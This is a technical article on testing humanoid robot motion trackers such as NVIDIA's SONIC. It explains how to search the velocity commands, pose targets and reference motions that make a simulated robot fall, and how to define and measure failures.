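# Searching for commands and reference motions that make humanoid robots fall

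## How a humanoid robot turns a command into movement

A humanoid robot has roughly the shape of a person, with two legs, two arms and a torso. It balances on two small feet, so it has to correct its posture many times a second, even when standing still. Engineers usually split its control into two layers. The upper layer decides what the robot should do. It may be a person with a joystick, a planning program, or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions or commands. The lower layer is a neural network called the tracker, which moves the joints so that the robot follows the command and stays upright.

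The split lets engineers change one layer without retraining the other. But the upper layer can also send the tracker a movement it cannot carry out, and then the robot may fall. Engineers can search for such commands early by running the tracker in simulation on many commands and steering the search towards those that make the robot fall. There appears to be no published study that optimises whole-body motions to make a humanoid fall. The evidence comes from related work, such as tests of trackers, motion-generating programs and four-legged robots.

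### From an instruction to motor torque

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete stack that can act on instructions such as "pick up a box". SONIC is a tracker that NVIDIA built for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. NVIDIA has released the code and a trained network, so other groups can test the same controller.

The instruction and the camera images first go to a vision-language-action model (VLA). These models are large and slow. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) puts their speed at a few outputs per second, while the robot needs control tens of times per second. In the simpler of the two interfaces that Luo and colleagues built, the VLA outputs target poses for the head and both wrists, a waist height, and the robot's target speed and heading, but nothing about the legs.

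In SONIC, a motion planner supplies the leg movement by generating a stretch of motion 0.8 to 2.4 seconds long, up to ten times a second. If the movement instead comes from a recording of a person or from a text-to-motion generator (a model that turns a written description into a motion), software has to convert it to suit the robot's different proportions and joints, a step called retargeting. *Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) retargets a motion by copying the direction of each human limb segment, keeping the robot's own limb lengths and restricting every joint to its limits. The calculation does not include weight, balance or motor strength.

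The tracker runs at 50 Hz. At each step it reads the joint angles and speeds, the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity and its own previous action, all over the last ten steps, along with the movement it should follow next. It receives no camera image and no information about the box. Its output is a target angle for each of the 29 joints. A separate loop sends the latest targets to the motors 500 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint turns the target into torque:

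τ = K_p (q_target − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's present angle and q̇ its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a damper. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) deliberately make the springs fairly soft in *BeyondMimic*, whose training set-up SONIC adapts. A target angle is then a way of requesting torque, and the joint need not reach that angle.

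### Three kinds of command

A command is whatever the tracker must follow. Commands differ a great deal in how much they settle in advance.

| Command | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | Forward, sideways and turning speed of the body | Where and when the feet land; the arms; the posture of the torso |
| Pose target | A position for part of the body, such as a hand, a joint or the pelvis | The route to the target and most of the remaining joints |
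| Reference motion | A timed sequence of whole-body poses | Joint torques and small corrections |

A velocity command is three numbers, but a reference motion for the G1 contains far more. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 38 numbers per time step: 29 joint angles, plus the body's linear velocity, rate of rotation and tilt. Its tracker takes 21 steps as input, ten of them in the future. SONIC takes ten future frames spaced a tenth of a second apart, which cover about one second. Even a full reference usually leaves the robot's absolute position on the floor unconstrained. Liao and colleagues move the reference along with the robot, because pushes and slips make some drift unavoidable.

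The less a command specifies, the more freedom the tracker has to keep the robot from falling. A robot that only has to walk forward at 1 m/s can take a short step or widen its stance when it stumbles. A reference motion also specifies where the foot goes, so if that placement is bad, the tracker has much less freedom to change it.

In SONIC, the planner converts a velocity command into a reference motion for the tracker to follow. A formula smooths unrealistic commands, such as a jump from 6 m/s forwards to 6 m/s backwards. Either the planner or the tracker may therefore cause a fall that follows a velocity command. Other controllers take the velocity directly and generate the footsteps themselves.

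Some stacks replace readable commands with a learned code. In *LeVERB*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025) pass such a code from a vision-language model running at 10 Hz to a controller running at 50 Hz. They argue that explicit commands often produce jittery motion because the upper layer predicts infeasible ones. SONIC's second interface is similar. A VLA using it to drive a physical G1 put a drill in a box and carried the box to a shelf in seven of ten trials. This kind of code acts as a compressed reference motion, but people can't tell from it where the robot's feet will go.

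### How a tracker learns

A tracker learns to turn commands into joint targets through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. It trains in a simulator, where falls do no damage. SONIC's training ran about half a million simulated robots at once on 128 graphics processors.

Luo and colleagues trained SONIC on recorded human motion. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture, retargeted it to the G1, and removed motions the robot could not execute, such as stair climbing and sitting, which left 611 hours. The clips cover 8,447 named kinds of motion, including walking, dance, combat, tool use and limping. These motions, and how often each one appears, make up SONIC's training distribution, the mix of commands the tracker was trained on.

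At every step, the simulator gives the robot a reward for staying close to the reference. Each tracking term in the reward has the form exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error and a larger σ makes the term fall more slowly as the error grows. For the position of SONIC's pelvis, σ is 0.3 m, so the term is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.37 for an error of 30 cm, and almost 0 for 60 cm. The term for the head, wrists and ankles has a smaller σ, 0.1 m, so it falls faster, and it has the largest weight of the tracking terms. Smaller penalties discourage jerky actions, unwanted contacts and joints at their limits.

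Liao and colleagues also stop a simulated run early when the height or tilt of the robot's main body strays too far from the reference, or when a hand or foot is at the wrong height. The tracker then loses the reward it could still have earned, so it learns to avoid whatever led to the stop. The next run starts from another moment of the motion, and moments that caused failures come up more often as starting points.

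Finally, the simulator varies the physics, because no simulation matches the real robot exactly. For SONIC, static contact friction ranges from 0.3 to 1.6, the body's centre of mass shifts by up to 10 cm, and periodic shoves change the robot's horizontal speed by up to 0.5 m/s in each direction. The simulator also perturbs the reference by up to 0.1 radian (about six degrees) at each joint. Noise of that size resembles sensor error much more than the error from a planner that outputs the wrong movement altogether.

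SONIC is a strong tracker by current standards. In simulation, it followed 98.5% of 7,016 clips showing kinds of motion absent from its training data. On the physical G1, it completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. Luo and colleagues warn that it may lose balance under more extreme conditions or in very dynamic motions. High averages like these also come from recorded human movements, nearly all of which are sensible, whereas a search can also choose motions that are not.

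### Familiar, feasible and trackable

Explaining a robot's fall by calling the command "out of distribution" conflates three properties. A command is inside the training distribution if the tracker's training included commands like it. It is physically feasible if some controller could execute it on this robot from its present state. It is trackable if this particular tracker executes it without failing the stated test.

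A command can be within the training distribution and still be infeasible. *OmniTrack* (2026) shows retargeted motions in which the feet slide, hover above the ground or sink into it. Retargeting usually considers only geometry, so these flaws end up in the training data, and more training cannot make a robot able to hover. Some groups filter out flawed motions. In *SONIC-K1* (2026), Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim adapted SONIC to the Booster K1, a smaller humanoid with 22 joints and no waist. They retargeted 142,220 clips, but only 62,427 passed an automatic check for faults such as feet below the floor, sudden velocity spikes and movements that need a waist.

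Whether a robot can perform a motion depends on its surroundings as well as its body. *OneSteer* (2026) compares several trackers on flat ground in simulation, and all of them fail on the same 18 stretches of motion, which involve 50 cm boxes, ladders, stairs and a 1 m jump. For example, the simulated robot was given the motion of climbing a ladder, but there was no ladder to climb.

A tracker can also fail on a command that is both familiar and feasible. Kolesnichenko and colleagues tested the first release of their tracker in simulation with the K1's real torque limits, sensor noise and a 40 ms actuation delay. It tracked 78.3% of 2,000 clips it had seen in training. After further training with the real torque limits and delays of up to 40 ms, it tracked 97.9% of the same clips under the same conditions. So roughly a fifth of the clips were familiar motions that the first release failed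 to track even though the simulated robot could perform them.

On a set of motions that involve contact with the ground, Ma and colleagues report success rates of 90.1% for their own tracker and 48.9% and 41.2% for two earlier ones, GMT and Any2Track. The robot could therefore perform most of the motions that the weaker trackers failed on. In the examples in *GenTrack* (2026), a pretrained tracker fails on deep crouches, rapid turns and moments when the robot's contacts change, but a version trained further succeeds. These examples suggest where to look for other feasible motions that make a tracker fail.

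SONIC shows the opposite case, where a robot can track a command that is unfamiliar. It succeeded on some unseen kinds of motion, including a roundhouse kick and a stage bow. These may still resemble motions it was trained on, since the training data included plenty of combat and performance. It failed on other unseen motions, including a cross-legged sit, which Luo and colleagues describe as far from the training distribution, and a floor-level "zombie crawl", which they say exceeds the robot's joint limits.

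The only implication that holds in general is that a trackable command is physically feasible, because the tracker is a controller and has executed it. This requires judging trackability and feasibility with the same allowed error. No robot can exactly match a reference whose feet hover 5 cm above the floor, but SONIC may still pass a test that allows height errors of 25 cm. In that case, the reference is both trackable and feasible to within 25 cm.

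The simulated robot also has to match the real one. The first K1 tracker was trained with knees that could produce 112 newton-metres of torque, while the manufacturer's deployment limit is 40. Success in that simulator shows only that a robot with much stronger knees could perform the motion.

### Why a tracker can follow a bad reference to the floor

Memmesheimer and Behnke generated eight motions from each of 200 written descriptions of movements and ran them all through the unmodified SONIC tracker in simulation. For 21 descriptions, 13 of them squats or bends, all eight motions ended in a fall. They write that a tracker "can regularise a reference but not replan it". In the examples they picture, the reference sinks and the robot follows it down.

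Regularising means performing a milder version of the requested motion. The same authors played 19 clips of jumps and similar movements on the physical G1. The robot never left the ground in 15 of them, and it finished standing in all 19. So the tracker does not follow every reference exactly, and sometimes this deviation keeps the robot upright.

SONIC's tracker cannot replan by recognising that a pose half a second ahead is out of reach and choosing another way to get down to a box. Its input contains about a second of future poses but not the goal they are meant to achieve. When it plays back a recorded clip, the frame counter advances 50 times a second even if the robot falls behind, so the error grows.

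Training may make matters worse by discouraging a tracker from refusing unsafe motions. Liao and colleagues end a training run early when the body's height differs too much from the reference. This rule ends the run if the robot falls, but also if it stays safely upright while its reference drops into a deep squat. The effect on refusal is an inference from the rule, and none of these papers tests it directly.

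The G1 can squat and kneel with its pelvis anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 m from the ground when SONIC's own planner supplies the motion. When Memmesheimer and Behnke switched to a different retargeting method, 11 of the 21 descriptions that had yielded no motion SONIC could execute upright now yielded at least one. The tracker and the robot were the same in those 11 cases, so the fault lay in how the first method had translated the movement.

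A planner can produce motions unlike those the controller has learned, which the controller then cannot follow robustly. Liao and colleagues call this general problem the "planning-control gap". Any replanning has to happen above the tracker, and it helps only if the planner receives the robot's actual motion. SONIC's planner builds each new plan on the trajectory it generated before, so if the robot has begun to tip, the new plan does not account for it. *HIPC* (2026) puts a different planner above SONIC that restarts each plan from the executed motion, and reports no falls in its evaluation.

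## Choosing which commands to test

A search needs a list of quantities to vary and a range for each. The commands that trackers already receive from AI models and human operators are a good guide to both. The measurements below come from physical and simulated humanoids. The researchers wanted their robots to succeed at ordinary tasks, so they report much more about robots departing from commands than about falls.

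### What a VLA sends

Humanoid VLAs differ in how much of the body they command. *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 numbers per time step: three for walking velocity, four for the roll, pitch, yaw and height of the waist, 14 for the arm joints, and five for the head, the hands and a skill mode. Learned controllers carry out the walking and waist commands, but simple position controllers move the arms, so the controller that balances the robot cannot slow down an arm swing. On a robot built like this, a search should vary arm and leg commands together.

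This VLA outputs commands for 100 time steps at once. The robot executes the first 40 steps and then switches to a newly computed sequence. The model generates each sequence from fresh random noise, guided by the latest camera image and joint readings, so a command can jump at the switch even if both sequences are smooth.

*HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) commands the robot with only ten numbers: three for velocity, one for pelvis height, and three for the position of each wrist. One controller moves all 29 joints of a Unitree G1, so it can bend the knees or waist to bring a hand to its target.

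In *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model commands the G1 by filling in a form. The model can set the pelvis height between 0.30 and 0.79 m, the pitch and yaw of the trunk, a series of hand positions with a duration for each, and a place to walk to. A planner converts the form into a reference motion that respects limits on joint angles and speeds and keeps the robot from hitting itself. The model gets a new image only when the command has finished, so it cannot correct a command halfway through.

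Other VLAs output a reference for every joint. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three interfaces on a physical humanoid by training a VLA on 40 demonstrations per task collected with each interface. Only the joint-level interface could do all three tasks, with average progress of 80% to 87%. An interface with velocity, height, and head and wrist targets could not open a pedal bin because it has no command for the foot. Joint references also give a search more ways to cause a fall.

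Some VLAs send learned codes instead. *CHAMP* (2026) outputs a SONIC motion code along with commands for the two hands. *MotionWAM* (2026) also uses motion tokens for the whole body, so the legs can help with the task as well as hold the robot up. *ω-0* (2026) compresses stretches of whole-body movement into sequences of discrete tokens, which its language model learns to predict. The search can't apply a limit such as "pelvis above 0.4 m" directly to a code, so it has to decode the code and measure the resulting motion.

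A few of the models that Kadam and Parsa survey map language directly to joint actions. These models have no separate command to vary, so a search would have to vary the language instruction.

Velocity commands can be unsafe even when a VLA chooses them sensibly. When *WholeBodyVLA* (2025) replaced its own controller with a velocity-based one, success fell by 24%. The robot stumbled, strayed from its path, or turned while walking forward, regardless of what the VLA had decided.

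### The gap between command and movement

Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *HWAM*, measured how far the movements of the LimX OLI, a full-size humanoid with 31 controlled joints, departed from its commands. Their measure, the action–execution gap, is the average absolute difference between each joint angle the upper layer commanded and the angle the robot's sensors reported one sample later.

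The average gap between commanded and actual joint angles was 4.420° on the humanoid and 0.648° on ALOHA, a pair of robot arms fixed in place. Part of this gap is lag, because a moving joint is always a little behind its target. When the researchers kept only moments when the command was nearly constant, the averages fell to 2.885° and 0.402°, so about two thirds of the humanoid's gap remained.

Yang, Rong and colleagues attribute the gap to the tracker's adjustments for balance, contact and the robot's dynamics. For example, if a reference moves the trunk while extending an arm, and the tracker changes the trunk movement to keep the robot balanced, the hand also ends up somewhere else. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with ALOHA doesn't isolate balance, because the two robots also differ in their motors, tasks and control software. The averages also don't show which joints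 have the largest errors, which matters because a four-degree error at the ankle affects balance more than the same error at the wrist.

A robot receives each new command in its actual pose, which usually differs from the pose that the last command specified. If a search starts every rollout in exactly the specified pose, it will miss the states from which a real robot receives most of its commands.

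In the same work, the HWAM model's joint commands differed from the demonstrated ones by 3.8° on average on recordings held out from training, which gives a rough scale for ordinary VLA errors. This average is within the range of the noise in SONIC's training, although the robots and trackers differ. Commands that topple a robot probably contain larger errors, or errors that push many joints the same way, so a search confined to average errors would find few of them.

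Gaps can be much larger for particular movements. Lu and colleagues gave the same reference motions to several trackers on a simulated G1. SONIC covered 90% of the commanded distance when walking forward, 39% when stepping back and 6% when stepping sideways. When the reference leaned 34°, SONIC leaned 11°. A tracker they trained further on their planner's motions ended its walks within 5% of the commanded distance.

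They then ran scripted policies through the same interface for 240 simulated episodes. The policies succeeded in 97.9% of episodes with the retrained tracker and 27.9% with SONIC. Most of the failures they describe are missed grasps, pushes and pulls that happened because the robot stopped too far from its target. The scripts used short side and back steps to line the robot up with tables and door handles. Someone who guessed the command bounds might have tested fast forward walking but left out those steps.

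### What goes wrong in teleoperation

In whole-body teleoperation, software estimates a person's pose and retargets it to the robot as the person moves. The tracker can therefore receive targets that are late, that jump, or that the robot cannot reach.

Some delay comes from computation. In *Beyond Retargeting*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured about 22 milliseconds per frame for retargeting. A tracker that needs future poses can add much more delay, because it has to wait for the operator to make them. In the same comparison, this wait was 180 milliseconds for SONIC and 1,900 milliseconds for GMT.

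*HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the whole delay by filming an operator and a physical G1 together and matching the peaks of their movements. SONIC took 245 milliseconds to respond. TWIST2, which retargets online but needs no future poses, took 120 milliseconds. HuMiT, which neither retargets online nor needs future poses, took a median of 65 milliseconds over 16 matched movements. Removing retargeting does not remove the delays from sensors, network and motors. Xu and colleagues' system needs only 0.6 milliseconds of computation, but in the punching clip they measured, the physical robot responded 147.5 milliseconds after the operator.

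A constant delay does not make the tracker more likely to fall, because it receives the same poses, only later. The risk arises when the operator sees a late response and corrects for it. Cao and colleagues report that operators of the slower systems had to pause and correct after each movement. To reproduce this, a search needs to include commands with late corrections and reversals.

Cao and colleagues cut SONIC's preview window from ten future frames to four, which reduced the delay to 145 milliseconds but also lowered simulated success on one collection of human motions from 79.8% to 59.5%. The search should therefore use the same preview length as the deployed robot, because a reference that is trackable with ten frames may not be trackable with four.

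Jumps can come from the retargeting calculation, which finds joint angles that put the robot's limbs where the person's are. In some arm or leg positions, a tiny change in the input produces very different joint angles. Cao and colleagues name this instability as a source of jittery and infeasible commands. Poor sensing adds more errors, for example when a headset loses track of an ankle or gives the wrong height for the pelvis.

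Xu and colleagues tested how trackers on a simulated G1 handle such errors. TWIST, TWIST2, GMT and CLONE are trackers from other groups. The table gives the percentage of motions each tracker completed.

| Tracker | Clean input | Half the input values missing | Noise of 30 cm on body positions | Drifting body height | Ballet and martial arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST | 91.1 | 90.1 | 63.4 | 82.9 | 44.7 |
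| TWIST2 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 40.9 | 4.6 | 43.0 |
| GMT | 88.7 | 88.4 | 46.8 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| CLONE | 87.3 | 84.0 | 61.7 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 95.7 | 93.7 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 60.7 |

Losing half the input at random had little effect, but a drift in height ruined the performance of two of the trackers. Random errors partly cancel, whereas a drift keeps the whole body shifted in one direction, so a search should include persistent errors such as drift.

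The height result may count some runs as failures in which the robot did not fall. A run failed if the pelvis was ever more than 25 cm from the reference height, so a tracker that followed a false height could fail the test even though the robot stayed upright. The figures don't show how many failures were of this kind.

Systems without online retargeting can still send a robot targets it cannot reach. HuMiT multiplies the operator's limb positions by fixed factors to suit the robot's proportions. When an operator used it to catch a thrown ball with the physical robot, two of ten attempts succeeded. Cao and colleagues attribute the misses to differences between the workspaces of human and robot arms and do not blame delay.

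### What to vary for each kind of command

A search over velocity commands needs to vary the forward, sideways and turning speeds, how long each speed lasts, and how quickly it changes. Yang, Li and colleagues trained their controller on speeds between −1 and 1 (metres per second, or radians per second for turning), with new values every three to eight seconds and a standing command for 10% of the simulated robots. *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025) also reserves 10% of its training commands for standing still. If an operator reverses direction every 0.2 seconds, every speed may be inside the training range, but the sequence is unlike those used in training.

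Yang, Li and colleagues tested 20 velocity commands on each axis, varying one axis at a time. This measures tracking accuracy well but doesn't test walking diagonally while turning. A search could instead use a schedule of three segments, each with three speeds and a duration. Such a schedule is defined by 12 numbers and can include starts, stops and reversals.

A pose target needs a position, a time to get there and a time to hold it. For their workspace test, Yang, Li and colleagues drew targets for both wrists from a cube 1.2 m wide, centred on the pelvis, with corners more than a metre from its centre. They gave the robot two seconds to settle, then measured for four. They counted a trial as feasible if the robot did not fall and its pelvis drifted less than 25 cm. An adversary should also be able to move the target before the robot has settled, as an operator would if the object the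 robot was reaching for rolled away.

For a reference motion, the search can vary the poses, their timing and the way one motion joins the next. It also needs separate limits on how fast each quantity changes, because average error does not measure smoothness. When Hu and colleagues sped up their vision-language-action model (VLA) by generating actions in one step, its prediction error fell from about 0.009 to 0.007, but progress on physical tasks dropped by roughly 20 percentage points. They suspect that the faster model's commands were less smooth.

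Combinations matter because each part of a command can affect the robot's balance. An outstretched arm moves the centre of mass forward, and a robot in mid-stride has only one foot under it. Either may be harmless alone but cause a fall when combined with the other. In the HANDOFF training, arm and height targets came from recorded motion and the simulator generated walking speeds independently, so the training covered many combinations of walking and reaching. But HANDOFF tested velocity and workspace separately, so good scores on both don't show that the robot can reach its furthest target while walking at its highest speed.

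The search should also vary the robot's starting state. A command to crouch may be easy to follow from a stand but impossible with one foot in the air. Random joint angles make poor starting states because many describe poses the robot would never reach. Running ordinary commands and saving the simulator's state at many moments gives the search better states to choose from. Xu and colleagues found that fixed offsets in starting position, heading and joint angles lowered success by less than six percentage points for every tracker they tested. Such offsets are apparently not the main danger, though they don't cover a robot starting mid-step.

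Every rollout should continue for a few seconds after the command ends. A robot can reach the last pose of a motion and then tip over because it arrived too fast.

### Two sets of bounds

A search with arbitrary bounds can find falls from commands that nobody will ever send. For example, alternating between full speed forward and full speed backward ten times a second can easily topple a simulated robot, but fixing that may not help a robot that sorts laundry. Bounds based on logged commands keep the search close to the robot's actual use. The logs show the usual range of each quantity, how fast it changes, and which combinations occur.

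The log should record what reaches the tracker, after any planner or smoothing filter has changed it, along with the robot's measured state. One could then set each quantity's bounds to cover, say, 99% of its logged values and rates of change. Separate ranges still allow combinations absent from the log, such as the deepest squat at the fastest walk. The adversary can keep the search close to real use by starting from a logged command and changing it by a limited amount. Lu and colleagues similarly measured accuracy using reference motions planned from the commands that their model had issued during its test episodes.

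But the commands most likely to cause a fall may be rare in logs. Operators learn which commands make a robot wobble and stop using them, and engineers end runs that look dangerous.

A new version of the VLA can also send commands unlike anything in the log, even if it learned from safe demonstrations. Hu and colleagues removed the joint readings from their VLA and switched it from absolute to relative joint targets. Each change alone made little difference, but with both, the robot drifted into unfamiliar states and failed catastrophically. Gu and colleagues had to stop some variants of their model on a physical robot because the movements were unsafe, although every variant had learned from the same 120 demonstrations.

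This is why the search needs a second, wider space, bounded by what the interface accepts. For the HITCH form, that would mean any pelvis height from 0.30 to 0.79 m. For a joint reference, it would mean every angle within the joint's limits and every speed the software allows. The wider space should include faults such as a frozen frame, a sudden jump, or a value sent in degrees instead of radians, which makes it 57 times too large. If the real system clips bad values before they reach the tracker, the simulation should clip them too.

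It makes sense to report results from the two spaces separately because they call for different responses. A fall inside the logged bounds is a fault that users could trigger today. A fall found only in the wider space is a reason to block the command, or prepare the tracker for it, before a new command source sends it.

### Describing a motion with fewer numbers

Velocity schedules and pose targets are short enough to search directly, but reference motions are too long. A five-second motion at 50 Hz has 250 frames, so a robot with 29 joints needs 7,250 joint angles, plus the movement of the pelvis.

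Besides being large, the space consists almost entirely of tremors. If the adversary can change each angle independently by up to 0.1 radian, it can move a joint an extra 0.2 radian between two frames that are 20 milliseconds apart. This adds 10 radians per second to the joint's speed, in a direction that can reverse at the next frame. Testing such motions reveals little about how the robot handles a badly planned squat.

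HuMiT's input, which Cao and colleagues call a compact reference, has 31 independent quantities per frame, or 7,750 over five seconds. These are the pelvis height, the body's linear and angular velocity, and the position and orientation of both wrists and both ankles. The input is compact because it leaves out the inner joints and all future frames. For a search, most of the reduction has to come from using fewer numbers to describe how a movement changes over time.

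There are at least four ways to choose commands to test: changing a clip's speed, editing it smoothly, varying the internal numbers of a motion generator, and rewording the generator's prompt. No published study appears to compare them on humanoid trackers, so the assessment below is based mainly on how each method works.

Time-scaling has one parameter, the speed factor c, which turns a recorded clip q(t) into q(ct). Joint speeds scale with c and accelerations with c², so playing a clip at 1.5 times its original speed makes the accelerations 2.25 times larger. Speeding clips up will find motions that exceed the motors' strength, make the feet slip or leave too much momentum at the end. Slowing a clip down can also make it infeasible. A jump with 0.2 seconds in the air rises about 5 cm. At half speed, the reference spends 0.4 seconds in the air but still rises only 5 cm, while a real jump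 of that duration must rise about 20 cm. Time-scaling cannot find a fall caused by a new pose or a misplaced foot, because it never changes the sequence of poses.

Smooth edits can change the poses. The search adds a few gentle bumps to the recorded clip:

q′(t) = q(t) + Σ_k w_k B_k(t)

Each B_k is a smooth curve that is nonzero for only part of the clip, and the adversary chooses its size w_k. With five curves for each of six quantities, 30 numbers describe the edits to a whole motion. The quantities should be ones such as pelvis height, trunk lean and foot position, from which software calculates the joint angles, because editing a knee angle directly would lift the foot off the floor or push it through. Smooth edits can make a squat deeper, narrow the stance or shift a step, and the size of the edit measures how far the failure is from a normal motion. Smooth edits cannot turn a walk into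 a crawl or produce the sudden jumps of a teleoperation fault, which need a separate parameter.

A text-to-motion generator builds each motion from a text description and random numbers called latent variables. Changing the latent variables while keeping the description fixed produces coordinated changes across the whole body. Searching this way can find the generator's own mistakes, including movements that look human but leave the feet hovering or the pelvis too far behind them. The search is limited to motions the generator can produce. A small change to a latent variable may also change the motion a lot, which makes it hard to say how unusual a failure is.

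An adversary that could only choose among codes learned from clean human motion would also miss many teleoperation faults. Xu and colleagues' controller converts incoming body positions into a combination of such codes. With 50 cm of noise on each position, it still completed 93% of simulated motions, while a version without the codes completed 8%. The codes remove most of the noise before the controller acts on it, so an adversary limited to them would struggle to produce a corrupted motion.

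Rewording the prompt covers the most varied set of motions, since changing one word can turn a squat into a cartwheel. It also finds failures that a user could cause by typing. Memmesheimer and Behnke found 21 descriptions that always ended in a fall with SONIC, which suggests that some kinds of request reliably cause falls. But words give poor control over amounts. A tester can't know how "bend a little lower" will change the pelvis height until the generator has run. The same prompt also produces a different motion for each set of random numbers, so one fall is weak evidence about the prompt itself.

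Testers can use these methods in sequence, first using prompts to find a kind of motion that causes trouble, then using smooth edits and time-scaling to find how deep or fast it must be before the robot falls. For teleoperation, recorded operator motion with added jumps, drift and missing data is a better starting point than generated motion.

### Example: picking an object off the floor

To pick up a small object, a humanoid the size of the G1 might stop in front of it, crouch, lean forward and put one hand down. The pelvis height, trunk lean and hand target can follow the HITCH command form. A full description also includes the speed of the crouch and the starting stance.

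The bounds below are illustrative, except for the wider range for pelvis height, which comes from a published interface. A team would fill in the middle column from its own logs and the last column from the range its software accepts.

| Quantity | Illustrative range from logs | Illustrative wider range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pelvis height | 0.40 to 0.65 m | 0.30 to 0.79 m |
| Forward lean of the trunk | 10° to 40° | 0° to 70° |
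| Hand target, distance in front | 0.25 to 0.45 m | 0.10 to 0.70 m |
| Hand target, distance to either side | 0 to 0.20 m | 0 to 0.50 m |
| Hand target, height above the floor | 0.05 to 0.20 m | 0 to 0.40 m |
| Time taken to crouch | 1.5 to 3.0 s | 0.4 to 5.0 s |
| Sideways distance between the feet | 0.20 to 0.30 m | 0.12 to 0.45 m |
| Distance of one foot ahead of the other | 0 to 0.10 m | 0 to 0.30 m |
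| Forward speed when the crouch begins | 0 to 0.1 m/s | 0 to 0.8 m/s |

Nine numbers now stand in for 7,250 angles. To turn them into a reference motion, the software first places the feet and picks a saved simulator state with roughly the right stance and speed. It then moves the pelvis from its starting height h₀ to its lowest height h₁ along a smooth curve:

h(t) = h₀ + (h₁ − h₀)(10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵), with u = t/T

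T is the time taken to crouch. The curve starts and ends with zero speed and zero acceleration. The trunk and hand can follow the same curve. At each frame, an inverse-kinematics solver finds angles for the 29 joints that put the body parts in the chosen places. The robot then holds the pose for two seconds and stands up.

The formula makes it possible to check the bounds before running anything. The greatest acceleration along the curve is about 5.8 × |h₁ − h₀| / T². Lowering the pelvis from 0.79 to 0.40 m in 1.5 seconds needs only about 1 m/s². Lowering it to 0.30 m in 0.4 seconds needs nearly 18 m/s², well above the 9.8 m/s² of free fall. Feet can't pull the body down towards the floor, so if the centre of mass moves with the pelvis, no controller can follow a crouch that deep in less than about 0.54 seconds. The wider space therefore contains impossible commands as well as hard ones.

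Balance is harder to check from the table. A deep crouch with the trunk upright can leave the centre of mass behind the heels, while a long reach with a strong lean can carry it past the toes. Yang, Li and colleagues found squats in retargeted human motion that the physical robot could not have performed. Before training, they corrected these squats by adjusting the hips, ankles and waist until the centre of mass was safely over the feet. If the deployed planner makes that correction, the search must include it too, or it will report falls that the full system would prevent.

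Some combinations have no solution. For example, with its pelvis at 0.79 m and its trunk upright, the robot cannot bring a hand to within 5 cm of the floor. One planner might reject this command, and another might return the nearest pose it can find. The search should save both the command's nine numbers and the reference motion that the tracker received, because the same command can produce a different motion if the planner changes.

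Even this small space is too large to cover exhaustively. Ten values for each quantity would give a billion crouches.

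## Deciding what counts as a failure and measuring the starting rate

Before searching these crouches, a team needs a rule for deciding which rollouts failed. It also needs to measure the starting rate, which is how often the tracker fails on ordinary motions not chosen for their difficulty. Without that rate, the team couldn't tell whether a hundred falls showed that the search works well or only that the tracker was already weak.

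All the measurements below come from simulated humanoids. Most of the failure rules need the exact height of the pelvis, which a simulator supplies and a physical robot usually can't measure. Kolesnichenko and colleagues had no motion-capture system for their Booster K1, so they could not report tracking error on the physical robot.

### Why a fixed height does not work

The simplest rule counts a fall whenever the pelvis drops below a set height, such as 0.5 m. A standing G1 has its pelvis about 0.79 m above the floor, but the pelvis also goes below 0.5 m when the robot squats to pick something up. Memmesheimer and Behnke reject this kind of rule because it would count every squat as a fall.

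A lower height limit only partly solves the problem. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) tests SONIC on a simulated G1 and counts a failure when the pelvis drops below 0.35 m or tilts more than about 75°. These limits are reasonable for the dance and the lunge it tests, but SONIC's own planner can request a squat at 0.3 m, which would count as a failure even if the robot performed it perfectly.

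*Movens-Zero* (Bu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines a fall by the height and tilt of the pelvis. A robot has fallen if its pelvis is below 0.20 m, tilts more than 85°, or is below 0.35 m and tilts more than 60°. The condition must last at least 11 control frames in a row (about 0.2 seconds), so a brief dip doesn't count. A deep squat with the trunk fairly upright doesn't count either, but lying down on command does.

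### Comparing the robot with its reference

Memmesheimer and Behnke compare the robot's pelvis with the reference pelvis. In their test, a rollout has fallen if any of these happens:

- the pelvis drops below 0.25 m
- the pelvis tilts more than 60° from vertical
- the pelvis stays more than 0.30 m below the reference for longer than 0.5 seconds.

Comparing the robot with the reference separates a collapse from a crouch, but the 0.25 m height limit stays the same for every reference. Memmesheimer and Behnke write that crouching references as low as 0.16 m pass when the robot tracks them. A robot that matched a 0.16 m reference exactly would be 9 cm below the limit, so it can pass only by staying higher than the reference. A search over very deep crouches should lower the limit or report those crouches separately.

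*GenTrack* counts a sustained collapse relative to the reference as a failure and never uses the robot's absolute height. It checks for a collapse only while the reference pelvis is at least 0.50 m high and within 60° of vertical. This avoids false alarms during squats but leaves the lowest part of a pick-up unchecked.

SONIC's rule measures tracking error rather than whether the robot falls. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) apply it to several trackers in *HumanTracker*. A run fails if the pelvis, an ankle or a wrist is ever more than 0.25 m above or below its reference height, or if the pelvis's orientation is ever off by more than 1 radian (57°). *Learning Expressive and Compositional Motion Representation via Spectral Skills* (2026) uses the same limits.

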